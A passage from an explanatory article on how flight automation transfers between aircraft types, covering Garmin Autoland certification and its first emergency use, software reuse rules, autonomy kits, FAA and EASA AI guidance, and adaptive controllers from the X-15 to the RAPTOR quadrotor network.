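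Unlike Autoland, an ordinary autopilot does not choose a destination, which is why Doug White had to fly his King Air to Fort Myers by hand in 2009.

Autoland still needs a working aircraft. Garmin says on its website that the system does not cover mechanical trouble, fuel exhaustion or flight controls that cannot move freely. Those limits would have excluded both Flight 232 and the airliner that glided to Gimli.

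### What engineers rebuild for each aircraft

Garmin developed the landing sequence on a Columbia, a single-engined light aircraft. According to Twin & Turbine, the engineers refined the autopilot, then built a servo to move the throttle. They spent much of their time on the last 200 feet, where the aircraft has to flare, raising its nose to slow the descent, and the nearby ground changes the wing's lift and drag. They worked on braking and steering on the runway last.

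In Corporate Jet Investor's *The greatest achievement*, Garmin representative McDougall says that fitting Autoland to other aircraft meant adding an activation button and an emergency braking system, and developing an autothrottle for each aircraft. The decision layer can command 120 knots in any aircraft, but the power needed to hold that speed depends on the engine, the propeller and the drag of the flaps. A turboprop's autothrottle must also keep the engine within its limits, as the King Air 350 version does, according to ASDNews' *Garmin Autoland and Autothrottle Now Certified for Retrofit* (2025).

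Many piston aircraft lack the equipment for the lower layer. A Garmin engineer named Straub told Avionics News (2021) that the company had no way to control the throttle or propeller on most of them, and that few had a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly. Satellite navigation does not measure height precisely enough for a landing. An aircraft descending at 3° and 100 knots sinks about 9 feet every second, so a height error of 10 feet makes the flare about a second early or late. If it is late, the aircraft may hit the runway before it has flared. Runways also slope, and a gradient of 1 per cent changes the height of the surface by 10 feet over 1,000 feet. Straub said a radar altimeter costs about $10,000, requires another antenna and adds weight.

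Even the decision layer depends partly on the aircraft. It needs the aircraft's landing distance to determine whether a runway is long enough, and the fuel consumption to determine whether an airport is close enough. If engineers left a small turboprop's landing distance in the software for a jet, the system could choose a runway that was too short and fly the approach to it without error. With the layered design, engineers can keep these figures in a known place where they can list and replace them, whereas Ariane 5's engineers had no such list for the software they reused.

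### Approval one aircraft at a time

Three more aircraft received approval for Autoland within about five weeks in 2026 (Daleo, 2026, *Embraer’s Autoland-Equipped Phenom 300EV Obtains Triple Certification*; Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*; Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*). EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

| Aircraft | Kind | Approved by | Announced |
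|---|---|---|---|
| Embraer Phenom 300EV | Twin-engine jet | FAA, EASA and Brazil's ANAC | August 2026 |
| Pilatus PC-12 PRO | Single-engine turboprop | FAA and EASA | September 2026 |
| Epic E1000 AX | Single-engine turboprop | FAA | September 2026 |

The PC-12 PRO shows that equipment can be installed well before its function is approved. Pilatus began delivering the aircraft in 2025 with Autoland installed, but owners could not use it until it was certified separately. The last step in certification was a set of flights that demonstrated everything from activation to engine shutdown.

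For a new aircraft, the manufacturer takes the design to the FAA, according to AVweb's *Garmin's Autoland*, published while Piper and Cirrus were preparing the first two aircraft with Autoland. For older aircraft, Garmin can obtain a supplemental type certificate itself. FLYING Magazine's *We Fly Garmin Autoland King Air 200* reported that Garmin had done this for the King Air 200 and planned to seek approval for the similarly equipped King Air 300 afterwards. The certificate for the larger King Air 350 followed in August 2025.

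Jets with the same maker and flight deck still need separate tests. Textron is developing three related Citation jets, all with Autoland. *Citation Gen3 Jets Advance Toward Autoland Certification* (Ryan, 2026) gives flight-test totals for each: nearly 1,100 hours for the CJ4 Gen3, more than 75 for the M2 Gen3 and more than 60 for the CJ3 Gen3. Those hours cover the whole aircraft, including hot-weather trials and electrical systems, so they don't measure how much work Autoland itself needs. The CJ4 has already completed a successful Autoland test, but the M2 still has to fly its own simulated emergencies. Garmin expects approval for all three in 2027.

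### Which evidence can move with the software

Regulators in the United States and Europe accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that airborne software is fit for approval. It sorts software into five levels by how serious a failure could be, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Developers must produce more evidence for software whose failure could do more harm.

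DO-178C also covers previously developed software, meaning software already approved in another aircraft or piece of equipment. The applicant first assesses what level the software needs in the new installation. If the level and the regulatory requirements are the same as before and the software is unchanged, the old evidence still counts. If engineers have changed the software, they must work out what else the change affects and test those parts again. If the new aircraft requires a higher level, the applicant must supply the evidence that the first approval did not require. If the processor is different, the applicant must repeat the tests of how the software and hardware work together.

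These rules save a great deal of work, but they would not by themselves have prevented the Ariane 5 failure. DO-178C mainly covers whether software meets its requirements. Ariane's alignment program met its requirements, but they were wrong for the new rocket. Engineers have to catch that kind of error when they derive the requirements from the vehicle and what it will do.

| Evidence | What can carry over | What the applicant does for the new type |
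|---|---|---|
| Software records and tests | All of it, if the software, its level and the requirements are unchanged | Tests of changed parts and whatever they affect |
| Safety assessment | Knowledge of how each component can fail | The consequences of each failure in this aircraft |
| Ground tests | Results for identical equipment | Tests of the equipment as installed |
| Flight tests | Methods and test plans | Approaches and landings in the aircraft itself |

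The second row matters because a component's faults can stay the same while their consequences change, as happened with the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack sensors.

For Autoland, the applicant has to show that each subsystem, such as the flaps or landing gear, operates when Autoland is active and stays still when it is not. The second requirement matters because a fault in a computer that can extend the flaps could extend them in the cruise, at a speed that might damage them. Fitting an emergency system therefore adds a small risk to every ordinary flight, and the size of that risk depends on the aircraft.

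Flight tests are the hardest part to transfer because so many factors affect a landing. Airliners have long had automatic landing systems for poor visibility, which fly an approach that the crew has set up. Airbus (2023), describing its own tests, lists weight, centre of gravity, wind, altitude and runway slope among the factors that affect the tuning of these systems. Its test pilots fly a very large number of approaches, and engineers complete the assessment in a simulator after confirming its accuracy against the flight results. They would need new flight data before they could rely on that simulator for another aircraft type.

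EASA also worked with the French manufacturer Daher to certify Garmin's Autoland on the TBM 940, a single-engine turboprop, although the system was already approved in another aircraft. According to EASA's *Emergency Autoland*, that work led to a test of the full system involving French air traffic controllers.

### The first emergency

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200, the same model White landed in 2009, left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew a wide circle to line up with the runway, landed and stopped.

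The aircraft dated from 1984, and a workshop had installed Autoland only in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. Engineers can therefore add this kind of automation to an aircraft designed long before the automation existed, if someone has done the work for that model.

The Helios 737 had no system that would choose a destination when the cabin lost pressure. The King Air had one, and it worked as designed.

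Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio although both pilots were conscious, healthy and wearing masks, and the controller treated the aircraft as one without a radio. AIN quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that the pilots chose to leave the system on. They were in cloud and icing over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could not use only part of the system, which the operator called "binary (all-or-nothing)". They were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The false message did little harm, because the controller would have cleared the runway either way. Autoland sent it because the designers had reasonably assumed that an aircraft landing itself has nobody fit to fly it.

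One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate, so confidence in Autoland has to come mainly from its tests. The flight was also a less demanding test than a real incapacitation, because two qualified pilots were watching throughout. Most of what is known about the pilots' decisions comes from their employer. The FAA said it was investigating.

### Kits for aircraft already in service

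Autoland takes over only in an emergency. Other developers want a system that can do most of a pilot's ordinary work and move between very different aircraft.

In the mid-2010s DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called ALIAS (Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System) to develop a removable kit that would add a high level of automation to existing aircraft without a redesign of each one. Aurora Flight Sciences, one of the contractors, put a robotic arm in the co-pilot's place to work the levers and used cameras to read the instruments. This avoided the problem of incompatible connectors by using the controls and displays that every aircraft already has for its pilots. Aurora flew versions of the system in light aeroplanes and a helicopter, and used the arm to land a Boeing 737 in a simulator. The system still needed the position of each lever, how far to move it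 and the right speeds.

The helicopter maker Sikorsky connected its system, MATRIX, more directly to the flight controls. It flew MATRIX in an S-76 helicopter, a Cessna Caravan aeroplane and a Black Hawk helicopter, and in February 2022 a Black Hawk flew with nobody aboard. The dynamics of a helicopter and an aeroplane differ far more than those of any two fighters or airliners, so the system's lower layers must have differed considerably between them. The flights were demonstrations, not certification of a kit that an operator could buy and move between aircraft types.

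Flying several aircraft proves that a system can be moved between them, but not how much work each move takes. To measure that, developers would need to compare the engineering time spent on the second and third aircraft with the time spent on the first. If the third took nearly as long as the first, the common layer would be saving little work. Developers also need to count approval time, since a kit that takes a month to install may take years to certify.

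Merlin, an American start-up, is taking its system through civil certification. In *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, Pete Muntean of CNN describes a flight he took in Merlin's experimental Cessna Caravan. The system took instructions by radio from someone playing an air traffic controller, answered in a synthetic voice and turned to the new course when the test pilot said "Authorize". It later flew the approach all the way to touchdown in a slight crosswind.

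The certification work mainly covers a flight control computer, which directs the aircraft's path, and a communication system, which turns spoken instructions about heading, height and speed into commands for that computer. These are outer-loop commands, which any aircraft can follow if its lower control layer is right. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that New Zealand's aviation regulator completed the third review of the software for both systems in August 2026. The review examined whether Merlin had tested the software against its requirements. It is not final approval, and the FAA would have to accept New Zealand's findings before the system could be approved in the United States.

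| Merlin | Status |
|---|---|
| Flight in a Caravan, take-off to touchdown | Demonstrated, with a test pilot aboard |
| Radio instructions turned into flight commands | Demonstrated with a mock controller |
| Software certification | Third review complete, final approval still to come |
| Use on the C-130, a four-engined military transport | A US Air Force contract worth more than $100 million |
| Passenger flights without pilots | Far away, by the company's own account |

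The C-130 will be the better test of portability, because flying it with the system will show whether the system works on a second aircraft. The contract to install it is evidence only that a customer believes in the idea.

### When the software has learned its task

Merlin's communication system uses machine learning to interpret speech, and the company says it has agreed with the New Zealand regulator on what evidence the machine-learning functions require. Such agreements are necessary because the ordinary rules depend on a developer being able to trace each part of a program to the requirement it meets. Nobody can do that for the thousands or millions of numbers in a neural network, because training, not an engineer, sets each one.

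The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned AI", which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning AI", which continues to change in operation. A regulator can examine the finished version of learned AI and then each update. The FAA regards learning AI as a research topic that may need new regulations, because a system could learn something wrong and become less safe than the version the regulator approved. The FAA expects existing regulations on aircraft systems to be adequate for learned AI but finds the more detailed guidance on software inadequate. It wants developers to gain experience first in small drones, experimental aircraft and functions whose failure would have minor effects.

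Pilots in an unfamiliar aircraft improve by changing what they do during the flight. Software that does the equivalent by continuing to learn falls into the class that the FAA is least ready to approve.

Developers might argue that a system is safe by showing that it has a few broad properties, instead of tracing every line of code. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply this approach, called Overarching Properties, to machine learning. The developer must show that the intended behaviour is right, that the system produces it, and that nothing else the system does is unacceptably dangerous.

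European rules are also unfinished. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI by its relationship to the people using it. Level 0 supports analysis with no link to decisions, level 1 assists people, level 2 acts under human oversight, and level 3 operates with little or no human intervention. EASA's first proposed AI regulations, published in November 2025, cover levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they leave out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. In June 2026, the agency extended its draft technical guidance to reinforcement learning and level 3 (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September the agency had not yet answered the public comments on its first proposal or published a second, which will cover particular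 areas of aviation.

EASA wants evidence that a system works within a declared range of conditions and that its training data represent those conditions. For a learned controller, those conditions would presumably include the aircraft type. Data from one type might then be weak evidence that the controller works on another, unless the developer could show that the learned part did not depend on how the aircraft responds.

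### One policy in five simulated fighters

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), published in August 2026, tests that kind of separation in simulated air combat beyond the range at which a pilot could see. The learned part is a policy, a program that chooses an action from what it observes. Each action can change the aircraft's heading by up to 45° either way, its height by up to 80 metres and its speed by up to 80 metres per second, and also specifies whether to fire. A conventional flight controller moves the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle to carry out the changes in heading, height and speed. In the standard scenarios, the policy chooses an action every 0.4 seconds, while the simulation updates the aircraft's motion in steps of 0.02 seconds or less.

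Sun and Tan used reinforcement learning to train one policy on the F-16 alone and another on five fighters. They then froze both policies and ran each in all five aircraft, for 960 one-against-one fights per aircraft, against an opponent that followed fixed rules. They ran these tests first with the flight controller's settings matched to each aircraft, then with the F-16's settings in every aircraft. For comparison, they tested a set of scripted tactics called Rule A.

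| Percentage of fights won | F-16 policy, matched settings | F-16 policy, F-16 settings | Five-aircraft policy, matched settings | Five-aircraft policy, F-16 settings | Rule A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 31.9 |
| F-15 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 52.9 | 35.7 | 3.8 |
| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 1.9 | 33.5 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 77.1 | 0.3 | 44.3 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 26.0 | 47.1 | 44.7 | 8.8 |
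| Mean of the four other than the F-16 | 45.5 | 13.2 | 52.7 | 20.4 | 17.1 |

In the four aircraft it had never flown, the F-16 policy won 45.5 per cent of its fights with settings matched to each aircraft and 13.2 per cent with the F-16's settings. Its decisions were therefore useful in other aircraft, but only when the control layer beneath the policy could carry them out. The difference was largest in the F-22, where the policy won 80.1 per cent of its fights with matched settings and none with the F-16's. The F-22 is probably an easier aircraft to win in, because Rule A also did best in it, so the 80.1 per cent does not mean the policy suited the F-22 better than the F-16.

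Varied training helped much less than matched settings did. Replacing the F-16 policy with the five-aircraft policy raised the mean for the four aircraft by about 7 percentage points, whichever settings they used. Matching the settings raised it by about 32 points. The five-aircraft policy almost never won in the F/A-18 or F-22 with the wrong settings, although it had trained on both. It might have done better if it had practised with mismatched controllers, just as the Dutch pilots who trained with mixed failures handled new failures better.

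How much the F-16's settings reduced performance in other aircraft varied enormously. In the F-4N, the F-16 policy lost about 6 points with them and the five-aircraft policy lost only 2. This agrees with the comparison of the Navion and the DC-8, where the same gain was tolerable in both. An engineer who tried the F-16's settings only in the F-4N could have concluded that they worked in any fighter.

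Chance does not explain the large gaps. With 960 fights, a win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the two F-16 results that should have been the same differ by only 0.3. But Sun and Tan could recover only aggregate results from this experiment, which predates the rest of the paper. Without records of individual fights, nobody can tell whether the F-22 with the wrong settings crashed, lost or ran out of time. Some figures also look odd. The five-aircraft policy's unrounded win rate in the F-22, 0.34 per cent, would be 3.3 wins out of 960. Draws or averaging might account for this, but it can't be checked without the missing records.

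Sun and Tan do not claim to have found a policy that suits every aircraft, and their simulator simplifies radar and missiles and omits weather. A policy that wins 80 per cent of its fights can also fly badly in the rest, so its win rate does not show that it is safe. The result is best read as a measure of the lower layer's contribution. People had prepared each fighter's settings in advance, and the simulator selected them by the aircraft's name, so no part of the system had to learn in flight how the aircraft responded.

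## Controllers that adapt in flight: from the X-15 to one controller for ten drones

The simulated fighters flew well only because someone had prepared settings for each one. Engineers have been trying to remove that step since the 1950s by building controllers that find a suitable gain in flight. One such controller now flies small drones of many designs it was not trained on. Adaptive controllers have a longer and more mixed record on larger aircraft, including a fatal accident.

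### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried to about 45,000 feet and released. It could climb above 350,000 feet, where control surfaces have almost no air to push against, and return to much denser air minutes later. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), dynamic pressure ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot. One of the three X-15s had the MH-96 control system, which adjusted its gains without measuring speed or air density.

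The pilot's stick commanded a rate of pitch or roll. The MH-96 passed this command through a simple model of the response its designers wanted, compared the model's rate with the aircraft's actual rate, and moved the tail surfaces in proportion to the difference. With a high enough gain, an aircraft follows the model almost regardless of its own characteristics. For example, if the gain multiplied by the strength of the controls is 10, the aircraft settles at 10/11 of the commanded rate, or 91 per cent. If thinner air halves the strength of the controls, the aircraft settles at 5/6, or 83 per cent, whereas a direct link from stick to tail would lose half its effect.

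However, a high gain can make the aircraft oscillate, and the highest safe gain depends on the strength of the controls. The MH-96 raised its gain until the control surfaces began a small, fast oscillation at the edge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a set size. In the invented roll example from earlier, instability begins when the gain K times the aileron strength L reaches 24. Such a system would move towards K = 6 in the gentle aircraft and K = 0.4 in the lively one, without being given L for either.

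The MH-96 flew 65 times. Engineers added pods to the wing tips and coated one side of the tail with heat-resistant material, making it an inch thicker than the other side. Neither change affected the handling. In a simulator, the system gave acceptable handling even when engineers altered the aircraft's stability so much that nobody could fly it without help from the system. In most phases of flight, though, pilots rated the two X-15s with conventional systems about as highly as the one with the MH-96. The MH-96 was most useful during re-entry. Its gain was already high when the aircraft met thicker air, so it damped the swings before the forces on the aircraft built up.

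Pilots did not like everything about this consistency. Lowering the landing gear normally disturbs an aircraft's balance, so the pilot can tell that the gear has moved, but the MH-96 cancelled the disturbance. The nose also stayed where it was as the aircraft slowed down, so pilots had to push the stick at a point in the landing where they would normally pull. Some trimmed the nose down beforehand to restore a more familiar feel. People in the tracking experiments seemed to notice that an aircraft had changed because they briefly flew it badly, and a controller that prevents those errors also removes that warning.

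### What the MH-96 could not adapt to

Engineers had tried a prototype on the F-101 fighter, but fitting the system to the X-15 still took a great deal of work. The X-15's control linkages had much more slack than the F-101's. During a simulated descent from high altitude, the gain started at its maximum, and the slack hid the small oscillation that should have lowered the gain as the controls became more effective. When a disturbance took up the slack, the gain was far too high and the pilot's stick shook. The engineers slowed the system's actuators and made the gain fall faster.

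Late in development, a flight with the ordinary control system made the tail structure vibrate. The MH-96 had much higher gains, so the engineers added a filter to keep it from causing the same vibration. The filter's delay caused new oscillations, so the engineers had to lower the whole range of gains. The MH-96 adapted to changes in the air, but its designers had to find the slack and the flexible tail themselves.

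In flight, the gain was often too low or too high. The system measured the movement of its own actuators regardless of the cause, so turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements could all lower the gain. Very large commands could saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation, which made the gain rise past its safe limit.

The X-15's tail made this more dangerous because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll and could move no faster than about 26° per second. On two flights, pitch commands used up all the available movement, and the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

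### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15 on a research mission to about 250,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes the sequence of events. The times below start when the B-52 released the X-15.

| Minutes and seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | An experiment's motor starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system for nearly three minutes |
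| 1:27 | Adams switches his main attitude instrument to a precision mode |
| 1:33 | He begins a planned rocking of the wings, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 2:44 | The aircraft passes the top of its climb, at about 261,000 feet |
| 2:58 | He takes direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
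| 4:30 | The MH-96 starts driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The MH-96 did not start this emergency. Managers had not required anyone to test the experiment's equipment under flight conditions before installing it. The attitude instrument also had two modes, and the evidence suggests that Adams read the precision display as if it were in normal mode, so his corrections did not remove the drift. Ground controllers could see signs of trouble but kept telling him he was doing well. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had ended the mission.

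The adaptive system still contributed in two ways. It switched on the small rockets based on its own gain, so electrical noise that lowered the gain could also interrupt the rockets, and Adams had no reliable control while the disturbance lasted. After the aircraft came out of the spin, the system's gain was too high and its actuators reached their limit, so nothing damped the aircraft's motion. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and Adams died. The resulting oscillation would probably not have occurred if he had switched off the MH-96 when he took direct control of the rockets, as he should have done. He was dealing with several failures at once and seems to have forgotten.

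*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5, conditions in which few aircraft have flown. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few crewed vehicles have had such a system, so the absence of other fatal accidents is weak evidence that adaptive control is safe.

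Adaptive control theory has improved a great deal since then. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the accident in a detailed simulation and used modern methods to design a replacement controller they describe as provably correct. Such a proof covers the aircraft only as its equations describe it, so its value depends on whether they include the slack, noise and saturated actuators that caused the MH-96's worst problems.

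### Adapting to damage on an F-15

Later researchers were mainly interested in damage and sudden failures. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* mentions an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wing sweep changed without the matching transfer of fuel. Its control system could not handle the resulting change in stability.

NASA tested adaptation on an F-15 fighter with canards, small extra wings ahead of the main ones. By changing how the canards responded to angle of attack, engineers could make the aircraft less stable in flight, as damage might. A simple neural network added corrections to the existing controller. It multiplied each input by a weight and adjusted the weight W by the rule

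dW/dt = −G(eB + L|e|W)

where e is the error, B the input, G the speed of learning and L a term that limits the weight's growth. The network ignored errors smaller than 120 per cent of those seen on a healthy aircraft in simulation, so that it would not keep adjusting to trivial ones.

Phase margin is the extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Without adaptation, the F-15's phase margin fell from 47° at the mildest canard setting Bosworth lists to 17° at the most severe one that pilots also flew with adaptation. Adaptation improved the stability margins and brought the aircraft's response closer to the one its designers wanted. But the controller's weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred and never settled.

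A jammed tail surface was harder. With one side of the tail stuck, pulling the stick produces half the usual pitching and a strong roll. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that pilots flying in close formation rated the damaged aircraft's handling on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average was 4 without adaptation and 5 with it, and one pilot's rating worsened from 4 to 7. These averages come from few ratings, but the flight recordings show pilots and aircraft moving out of step, with each correction adding to the next swing.

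The cause was a feedback loop in the learning. One of the network's inputs was the existing controller's correction, which came from the same error that drove the learning. Because of delays of about 0.05 seconds between computers, every stick movement produced some error, even when nothing was wrong. The error increased the weight, which raised the effective gain, causing oscillations and more error. Pilots were also adjusting their control. In slides on the programme, Bosworth describes the problem as an interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the system's. If both respond to the same error by correcting harder, the combined correction can be too strong.

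The engineers removed the troublesome input and simplified the learning. In later flights with a simulated jammed surface, the revised controller performed significantly better than both the first version and the aircraft without adaptation. Adaptation can therefore help a damaged aircraft, although the first version made this failure worse. In both the X-15 and the F-15, the adaptive part belonged to a controller that engineers had designed for one particular aircraft.

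### One controller for many quadrotors

A quadrotor is a drone with four propellers that steers by running its motors at different speeds. Changing even a propeller or battery can mean retuning it. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) describes a single neural network that flies a wide variety of quadrotors without retuning. The network receives the drone's position, attitude, velocity and rates of rotation, and its own last four motor commands, and produces the next four. It commands the motors without a conventional controller in between, so RAPTOR tests whether software can generalise in the inner loop, where the fighter policy relied on settings that people had prepared.

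The network needs a memory because a single set of measurements does not reveal what the drone can do. Suppose a level drone uses a fraction f of its maximum thrust, and its thrust-to-weight ratio (maximum thrust divided by weight) is r. Ignoring drag and motor delay, its upward acceleration is

a = g(fr − 1)

At 40% of maximum thrust (f = 0.4), a weak drone with a maximum thrust-to-weight ratio of r = 1.5 accelerates downward at 0.4g, while a powerful one with r = 5 accelerates upward at 1g. The two can have the same position and attitude before the command takes effect. Afterwards, r can be calculated from the upward acceleration a, since r = (1 + a/g)/f. A network that keeps a record of its commands and the resulting motion can make a similar estimate.

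Training used a method the researchers call meta-imitation learning and began with simulated drones. They drew a thrust-to-weight ratio between 1.5 and 5 and a mass between 20 grams and 5 kilograms, then worked out plausible arm lengths, thrust and inertia from these, because real drones do not combine mass, size and power in every possible way. They also varied how quickly the motors responded.

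1. For each of 1,000 simulated drones, train a separate network, the teacher, by trial and error. The teacher earns a reward for staying in flight and loses some for distance from the target, a wrong attitude and abrupt commands. Leaving the permitted range of position or speed costs it 100 points.
2. Let one student network fly every drone, without telling it which one it has.
3. At each moment of those flights, calculate what that drone's teacher would have commanded.
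4. Adjust the student to reduce the squared difference between its command and the teacher's, and repeat from step 2 for 1,000 rounds.

The teachers received information that the student did not, including the true motor speeds and any outside force on the drone. Without using its history, the student could do no better by this measure than average the commands of all the teachers that might be right, which would suit few drones well. To do better, it had to infer how the drone responds from past commands and motion.

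In the first ten rounds, the teachers flew and the student learned only from the recordings. After that, the student flew, which let it practice recovering from its own mistakes, something it could not do by copying expert flights alone. Eschmann and colleagues had first tried training a single network with memory directly by trial and error, but saw no sign that it was learning to fly all the drones.

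Each teacher trained for a million steps, equivalent to less than three hours of flight, and all 1,000 learned to fly well. Training them took about 34 hours on a laptop, and training the student took another 1.9 hours. The student has 2,084 parameters and uses less than a tenth of the computing power available on even the smallest drone tested.

### What the network works out in flight

Those 2,084 numbers never change in flight. The network adapts by updating its hidden state, a set of 16 numbers, at every step and using it to choose the next command. RAPTOR is therefore an adaptive controller that no longer learns. In the FAA's terms, described earlier, it is "learned AI", although its behaviour depends on which drone it is flying.

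Eschmann and colleagues used a probe to find out what the hidden state contained. The probe was a formula that multiplied each of the state's 16 numbers by a constant and added the results. They recorded 100 new flights for each of the 1,000 simulated drones, fitted the probe to 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. It predicted the thrust-to-weight ratio with an R² of 0.949, meaning that it accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation between drones. Its typical error was about 0.22, compared with about 1 for guessing the average every time.

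Nobody had trained the network to estimate this ratio. The estimate quickly reached roughly the right range and kept improving during the flight. The probe does not prove that the network uses the information as an engineer would, and its test flights used the same 1,000 drones as the training. Flights on unfamiliar drones are better evidence that the method works.

### Ten real drones

The researchers flew the network on ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. The drones differed in motors, propellers and electronics, and one had a flexible frame, although every frame in training was rigid. The heaviest was a standard drone whose weight included 1.2 kilograms of water bottles. It could hover with that load and follow a path with half of it.

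The drones also flew figures of eight, some taking 5.5 seconds per loop. On the Crazyflie, a 35-gram research drone, Eschmann and colleagues could compare RAPTOR with networks that other experiments had tested on the same path.

| Crazyflie, 5.5-second loop | Typical distance from the path | Horizontal distance only |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained for the Crazyflie | 0.17 m | 0.15 m |
| RAPTOR | 0.19 m | 0.19 m |
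| Two other learned controllers | 0.23 and 0.25 m | 0.21 and 0.24 m |

RAPTOR's error was about 12 per cent larger than the dedicated network's, or 27 per cent counting only horizontal error. That is a small increase for a controller that also flew nine other drones, with a similar average error on this path. None of the controllers in the table could use information about the path ahead, so a controller dedicated to one drone that could use it might do better than all of them.

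Other tests changed the drone or disturbed it. The researchers replaced one, two and then three of a drone's two-bladed propellers with assorted three-bladed ones. The network still kept the drone stable and flew it along a path, although in training all four propellers on a drone had always produced thrust in the same way. When someone struck a hovering drone hard enough to tip it past 90°, it lost height but recovered. When someone rested a tool on top of a drone, it adjusted to the extra weight and returned to its height.

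In the test most like a pilot taking over an unfamiliar aircraft, a person flew a drone to 4.5 metres per second and then switched the network on in mid-air. The network's hidden state began at zero, so it held no information about this drone, but the network still brought the drone under control. The researchers say that the network adapts within milliseconds. People in the tracking experiments took seconds, but those experiments used different vehicles and different changes, so comparing the times does not show which adapts better.

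Measurement delays caused more trouble than unfamiliar propellers. Several drones bobbed slowly up and down, mostly ones that received velocity measurements directly from cameras in the room. The researchers reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds. The network relies heavily on changes in velocity to estimate the effects of its commands, so a late measurement probably makes it link a change to the wrong command. Adding accelerometer data greatly reduced the problem. The researchers also had to rearrange the motor commands for drones whose motors were numbered differently.

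RAPTOR also performed worse outside the range of its training. In another simulator, it flew a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, more than twice the maximum of 5 it had trained on. It kept control and followed fast paths, but with a large error in height. The formula above suggests why this case is hard, since a drone with a ratio of 5 hovers at 20 per cent thrust, while one with a ratio of 12 accelerates upwards at 1.4g at that setting. When the researchers limited the drone's thrust to give it a ratio of 5, RAPTOR tracked the path very well.

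Within its range, RAPTOR disproves the claim that software can generalise only in the outer loop, though it had far more varied practice than any pilot gets. The 1,000 teachers alone flew the equivalent of nearly four months.

A controller can generalize without memory. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a racing drone to fly courses it had never seen. It completed about 70 per cent of unseen courses in simulation, and a version with memory scored 13 per cent lower on a combined measure of success and speed. The drone could sense the position of the next gates directly, so it had little to infer from the past. RAPTOR, by contrast, needs past measurements because the current ones don't show how powerful a drone is.

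### A controller that must be told what it is flying

A controller can work on many vehicles and still be unable to fly a new one. In *Generalist AI Control*, Agyei and Sarhadi (2026) trained one network on 25 systems, including a chemical reactor, an underwater vehicle, the altitude of a Crazyflie drone and the pitching motion of a Boeing 747. The network learned from 314,630 examples produced by conventional controllers, each designed for one of the systems.

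The network flew the simulated 747 about as well as the conventional controller designed for it. After a commanded change, the network took 1.4 seconds to make most of the change and 2.35 seconds to settle, while the conventional controller took 1.2 and 2.85 seconds. The network also controlled the height of a real Crazyflie drone. When the researchers restricted the controls in some other simulated systems, the conventional controllers oscillated or lost control while the network remained stable. The conventional controllers seem to have lacked the standard protections against this problem, so that comparison may overstate the network's advantage.

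The network needs a numbered tag to identify the system it is controlling, because it does not work this out from the system's response. It cannot control a system outside its training set. Agyei and Sarhadi compare the tag to a person's awareness of which machine they are operating. But pilots can also fly an unfamiliar type by moving the stick and watching how the aircraft responds. The network is more like the simulated fighters than like a pilot, because in both a label selects behaviour prepared in advance.

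The 747 model in this experiment was also much simpler than the real aircraft. It used two equations to describe pitching motion in one flight condition, with one control and one output, and left out roll, yaw, flaps, engines and changes of speed. Controlling this model well shows that a network can reproduce a pitch controller, but it provides little evidence about whether a network could fly an airliner.

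### From quadrotors to airliners

Quadrotors are unusually well suited to RAPTOR's method. The simulated ones all had four motors in the same arrangement and obeyed the same equations, differing in mass, size, thrust and delay. Aeroplanes differ in the number and kind of their controls, as well as in how effective those controls are. Some roll with ailerons alone, others also use spoilers or the tail, and engines may sit below the wing, on the tail or in the nose.

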